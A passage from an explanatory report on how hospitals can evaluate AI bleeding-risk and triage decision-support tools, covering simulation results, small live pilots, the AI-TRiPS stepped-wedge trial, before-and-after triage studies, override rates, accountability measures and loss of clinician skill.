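| Bleeding, and the tool flags it | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Bleeding, and the tool displays a low risk | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Suppose the tool would flag 80 out of every 100 bleeding patients. If real teams behaved like the simulated ones, eight more of those 80 would get blood in time, but seven fewer of the 20 it missed would. Overall, one more patient would get blood in time, but seven would miss the prompt treatment they would have had without the tool.

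The low estimate seems to reassure teams that should stay worried. The developer could remove it, leaving the findings and any warning on the screen, and the hospital could then repeat the test. Even a good result would need checking with real patients. Participants know they are in a simulation and may expect a trick, and TraumaFlow's prompts about tranexamic acid worked much better in the simulator than at a real trauma centre.

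### Two small live studies

APPRAISE has reached the limited live stage. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2023) reproduces, Reisner leads a pilot at Massachusetts General Hospital that began in February 2023 and aims to use the system at the bedside for 20 injured adults. The researchers count the sessions in which the software produces errors. They also ask clinicians each time whether it helped or harmed the patient's care, and whether the risks of continuing to use it exceed the benefits. The data will help them calculate how large a proper trial needs to be.

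The pilot has no posted results. It is expected to finish collecting its main data in December 2027, and a later copy of the entry, Clinical Trials Finder's *APPRAISE 2.0*, still lists it as recruiting.

A study of 20 patients can reveal frequent software crashes, but it is too small to show that the tool is safe. Even if clinicians reported no harm in any of the 20, the true rate of harm could be as high as 14%. A leader misled by the tool may not know it, and may sincerely report in a survey that the tool helped. Any clinician involved can also keep a patient out of the study if they doubt the software suits that patient. This is a sensible protection, but it may exclude the cases where the tool would do worst.

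Lagasse (2024), in *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*, reports that American regulators cleared a related product, APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app that assesses bleeding risk from heart rate and blood pressure. The clearance came before these results, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a cleared trauma tool has already passed a bedside trial.

The digital trauma handover study at the Royal London Hospital tested a simpler system, in which London's Air Ambulance sent injuries, vital signs and treatments to the hospital electronically before the patient arrived. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Digital trauma handover* (2025), lists usability, mental effort and clinicians' opinions as the main outcomes. After each resuscitation, clinicians also estimated the patient's risk of death, clotting failure and major bleeding, for comparison with what happened.

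The study finished in February 2026 with 129 participants, and the version of its entry edited that March had no results. The participant count is hard to interpret because both clinicians and patients could take part. An earlier version of the entry listed a plan for 60 clinicians across 300 air ambulance callouts.

The study's scientific title is "Digital decision support to reduce time to treatment in trauma", but time to treatment isn't among the listed outcomes, and there is no comparison group. The results may show whether doctors like the system and how well they estimate risk, but probably not whether patients got blood sooner.

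### The AI-TRiPS trial in London

AI-TRiPS is a larger and more informative test. The University of Aberdeen, a partner in the study, describes it as one of the first randomised controlled trials of AI decision support in trauma care. Queen Mary University of London is running the £1.8 million trial, and a US military research programme is funding it.

The device is a dashboard that hospital teams see before the patient arrives. It displays live data from the ambulance crew together with the estimated chances of death, clotting failure, red cell transfusion and kidney injury. The trial will cover patients aged 16 or over whom London's Air Ambulance brings to one of the four major trauma centres. DataLookout's *Clinical Evaluation of an AI Risk Prediction System (AI-TRiPS)* lists Barts, St George's, Imperial and King's College as the hospital trusts involved.

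The trial has a stepped-wedge design. All four centres start with standard care, then switch to the dashboard one at a time, in random order, and keep using it. The schedule below shows the simplest form of this design, with a letter for each centre.

| Centre | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | Dashboard | Dashboard | Dashboard | Dashboard |
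| B | Standard | Standard | Dashboard | Dashboard | Dashboard |
| C | Standard | Standard | Standard | Dashboard | Dashboard |
| D | Standard | Standard | Standard | Standard | Dashboard |

Suppose London's ambulances start carrying a better blood product in period 3. Patients at centres C and D, which don't yet have the dashboard, would benefit too, so the researchers could separate much of that improvement from the dashboard's effect. Everyone in a centre also starts using the dashboard at the same time, which suits a tool that the whole team sees.

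However, four centres can switch in only 24 possible orders, so a test that relied purely on the random order could never produce a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%. The researchers will probably use statistical models that extract more information from the data by making assumptions about how results change over time. Doctors who move between hospitals could also take what they learned from the dashboard to a centre that doesn't have it yet.

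The trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry, as reproduced by Syfrah, makes clinicians' behaviour the primary outcome. Just after the initial resuscitation, senior doctors estimate the patient's chances of death, clotting failure and kidney injury, and how many units of red cells the patient will need in 24 hours. They rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and their mental effort from 1 to 9. The researchers then compare the estimates with what happened, mainly using the Brier score, which is the average of:

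(estimated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't

A doctor who estimates an 80% chance of clotting failure scores 0.04 if the patient has it and 0.64 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The 13 secondary outcomes include the appropriateness of decisions, time pressure, patient outcomes and safety. Starting with behaviour makes sense because deaths are a very insensitive measure. AI-TRiPS aims for 1,200 participants, but a simple two-group trial would need about 12,000 bleeding patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. A hospital that treats 80 such patients a year would take 150 years to recruit that many.

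But the primary outcome could improve even if doctors' judgement doesn't. A doctor who has just seen "60%" on the dashboard can write 60% on the questionnaire, and if the model is accurate, her score improves. Whether decisions are appropriate matters more for accountability. The estimate of red cells is also partly self-fulfilling, since the people who make it may decide how much blood to give. And because the dashboard combines ambulance data with AI predictions, a good result won't show which helped. Adding a third group of hospitals with only the ambulance data would separate their effects, but London has just four major trauma centres.

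The entry gives a start date of 1 June 2026 but still listed the trial as not yet recruiting when it was last updated that month. The main results are expected to be complete in June 2027 and everything else in December 2027. There are no results yet.

### What a before-and-after gain can prove

Most hospitals will install the tool and compare the months before with the months after, rather than run a randomised trial. Andrew Taylor and colleagues made this kind of comparison in an emergency triage study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The study is sometimes dated 2026, perhaps because Xi (2026) summarised it that September in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

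Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how the tool works and reuse the study's data. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and way of arriving to predict three outcomes: death in hospital or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. Within seconds, the triage nurse sees a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons in plain language. The nurse can choose a different level. Three American emergency departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before and after each introduction.

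| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits, excluding patients who left early | 81,464 | 89,259 |

Nurses also became better at identifying patients who would need critical care. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

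We can be fairly confident that nurses used the tool and that it changed the levels they assigned. The share of patients at the two lowest levels rose by almost half, and a change of season is unlikely to explain that. It is less certain that the tool shortened stays, because the 180 days before it was introduced and the 180 days after fall in opposite halves of the year. The first and last departments both started in spring, so their results compare a winter with a summer, and the first department's winter was 2020–21, during the pandemic. Some of the extra visits may have been patients coming back.

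A trend that began before the tool was introduced can mislead in the same way. If stays had already been getting two minutes shorter each month, the "after" average would be 12 minutes lower even without the tool. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer, accept that unmeasured factors could explain part of the gain. Xi's full title says that AI-supported decisions "led to" the improvements, which this design can't prove.

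A simpler change might have worked as well. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026) describes a Mayo Clinic field trial in which a simple checklist for deciding where to send patients also shortened stays. So a hospital should compare an AI tool with the best low-cost alternative, which in trauma might be a bleeding score on a card and a better pre-alert.

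Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) also reports that Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so they couldn't tell whether better triage made anyone healthier. The departments' revenue rose by $15.4 million, mostly because they saw more patients, but that increase is not evidence about survival.

A trauma hospital that can't randomise can still improve on this design by collecting at least a year of data before launch, comparing the same months in each year, and tracking a similar hospital without the tool. If time to first transfusion drops only at the hospital with the tool, season and national trends become much less likely explanations.

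### Why an override rate says little

Hospitals often track the rate at which clinicians reject a tool's advice, because software can count rejections automatically. A better measure requires the leader's first decision, the tool's advice, the leader's final decision and a fair judgement of whether the first decision or the advice was right. Suppose a hospital has all four for 60 invented cases in which the leader's first decision differed from the tool's advice and one of the two was right.

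| | Cases | Leader switched | Leader held firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader first wrong, tool right | 40 | 26 (65%) | 14 |
| Leader first right, tool wrong | 20 | 5 | 15 (75%) |

Leaders accepted 65% of the good advice, and the other 35% is under-reliance. They rejected 75% of the bad advice, and the other 25% is over-reliance. The leaders would have been right in 20 of the 60 cases on their own, and they were right in 41 after seeing the advice. Obeying the tool every time would have made them right in 40.

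These leaders overrode the tool in 29 cases, or 48%. At a second hospital, leaders also override it in 29 of 60 cases, but they accept only 16 of the 40 good recommendations and override only five of the 20 bad ones. They are right in 21 cases and make about twice as many mistakes as the first group, even though the override rate is the same.

The override rate also depends on the tool. Good leaders should override a better version less often, but so will leaders who have stopped thinking for themselves, so a falling rate doesn't show which has happened. In the triage study, nurses who usually agreed with the software outperformed it, while those who seldom agreed did worse than it did. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when to agree. If so, telling everyone to agree more often wouldn't make the others any better.

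The two percentages also have limits. With only 20 cases, a result of 75% could reflect a true figure anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The percentages leave out mistakes that the leader and the tool share, which the hospital has to count separately, and they treat every mistake as equally harmful. They also require recording the leader's first decision, which is easier before the patient arrives or in simulation than during a resuscitation.

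### Measuring whether the leader is in charge

A leader can score well on reliance and still be unable to explain her decisions, for example if she has a good instinct for when the tool's output looks wrong. Accountability therefore needs its own measures, but there seems to be no established scale for trauma teams. The first four measures below are proposals.

| Measure | How to collect it | Validated? |
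|---|---|---|
| The leader can state her decision and her reason | A short interview soon after the case, which two reviewers compare with the log | No |
| She knew the tool's output in time to use it | The log's times for "leader told" and for her order | No |
| Juniors override when they should | Simulated cases with right and wrong advice | Not for trauma; Festor and colleagues used a similar test with intensive care doctors |
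| Unaided skill holds up | Simulated cases without the tool, before launch and every six months | No |
| Leaders estimate risk accurately | Brier score | Yes, for the accuracy of predictions only |
| The tool is usable and not too tiring | System Usability Scale; Paas Mental Effort Scale | Yes, for usability and effort only |

For the first measure, an interviewer could ask the leader what she decided, why, and what finding would have changed her mind. "I activated the protocol because the view on the scan was poor and she was still grey" is a good answer, while "It was at 31%" is a weak one, even if the patient did well. If possible, the interview should take place before the leader knows the outcome. Some people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so the reviewers should also check whether the finding she mentions was available to her when she gave the order.

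The timing measure is cruder but harder to fake. If the log shows that leaders heard the advice before deciding in only 55 of 100 cases, the hospital can't claim that they considered it in the other 45. The hospital should count cases with no recorded time as failures, because leaving them out would raise the figure whenever the scribe was too busy to record the time.

Testing juniors only with wrong advice would give high scores to those who reject everything. Suppose junior leaders in simulation reject 14 of 20 wrong recommendations and 12 of 20 right ones, while attendings reject 14 of the wrong ones and only 4 of the right ones. Both groups stop the same amount of bad advice, but the juniors can barely tell it from good advice. They may need more practice with the tool, or a rule that they call the attending when they disagree with its advice.

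Researchers could validate these measures by checking whether they detect problems created on purpose. In simulations, they could give some teams two minutes to consider the advice and others five seconds, or hide the tool's inputs from half the teams. If leaders' explanations get the same scores either way, the interview isn't measuring what it should. Two reviewers should also give the same interview similar scores.

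### Training and loss of skill

Emanuel and colleagues warned in their *JAMA* viewpoint that leaders who rely on a tool may lose the ability to check it. A resident who has never led a resuscitation without the tool may not develop that ability at all. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results would miss this, so the hospital should also compare this year's new leaders with those who trained before the tool was introduced.

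Measuring loss of skill requires a baseline from before launch, because nobody can measure unaided skill afterwards in people who already use the tool every day. London may have one, since the doctors in the digital handover study recorded their own risk estimates without any AI predictions. AI-TRiPS won't measure loss of skill directly, because its centres never switch back to working without the tool.

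Live cases are also too few to tell a decline from bad luck. If ten leaders share 80 bleeding patients a year, each treats only about eight. Simulated cases are better. If ten leaders each judge 20 recorded cases, the hospital has 200 decisions to assess, and a fall from 160 correct to 140 would be worth investigating. The cases should be new each time but equally difficult, and some should resemble those the tool tends to get wrong.

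Training should cover work both with and without the tool. New trauma team leaders can start with simulated cases in which the tool's advice is right, wrong or missing. Because no real patient is waiting, they can give their own view first each time. Leaders who already use the tool need regular sessions with it switched off. Residents often move between hospitals, so if the only training is a single day at launch, most people on the night rota will soon be untrained.

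The hospital should include these results in its continued monitoring, along with calibration, alert rates and the two reliance percentages. Saleem and colleagues found that plans for monitoring drift were often weak. Monitoring only the model will not detect changes in the people using it. If unaided skill falls, the hospital should first increase practice without the tool. If skill keeps falling, the hospital can no longer count on the leader to catch the tool's mistakes. It should then withdraw the tool or provide another check, such as a second senior doctor on call, and state in its policy that the leader no longer serves as that check.
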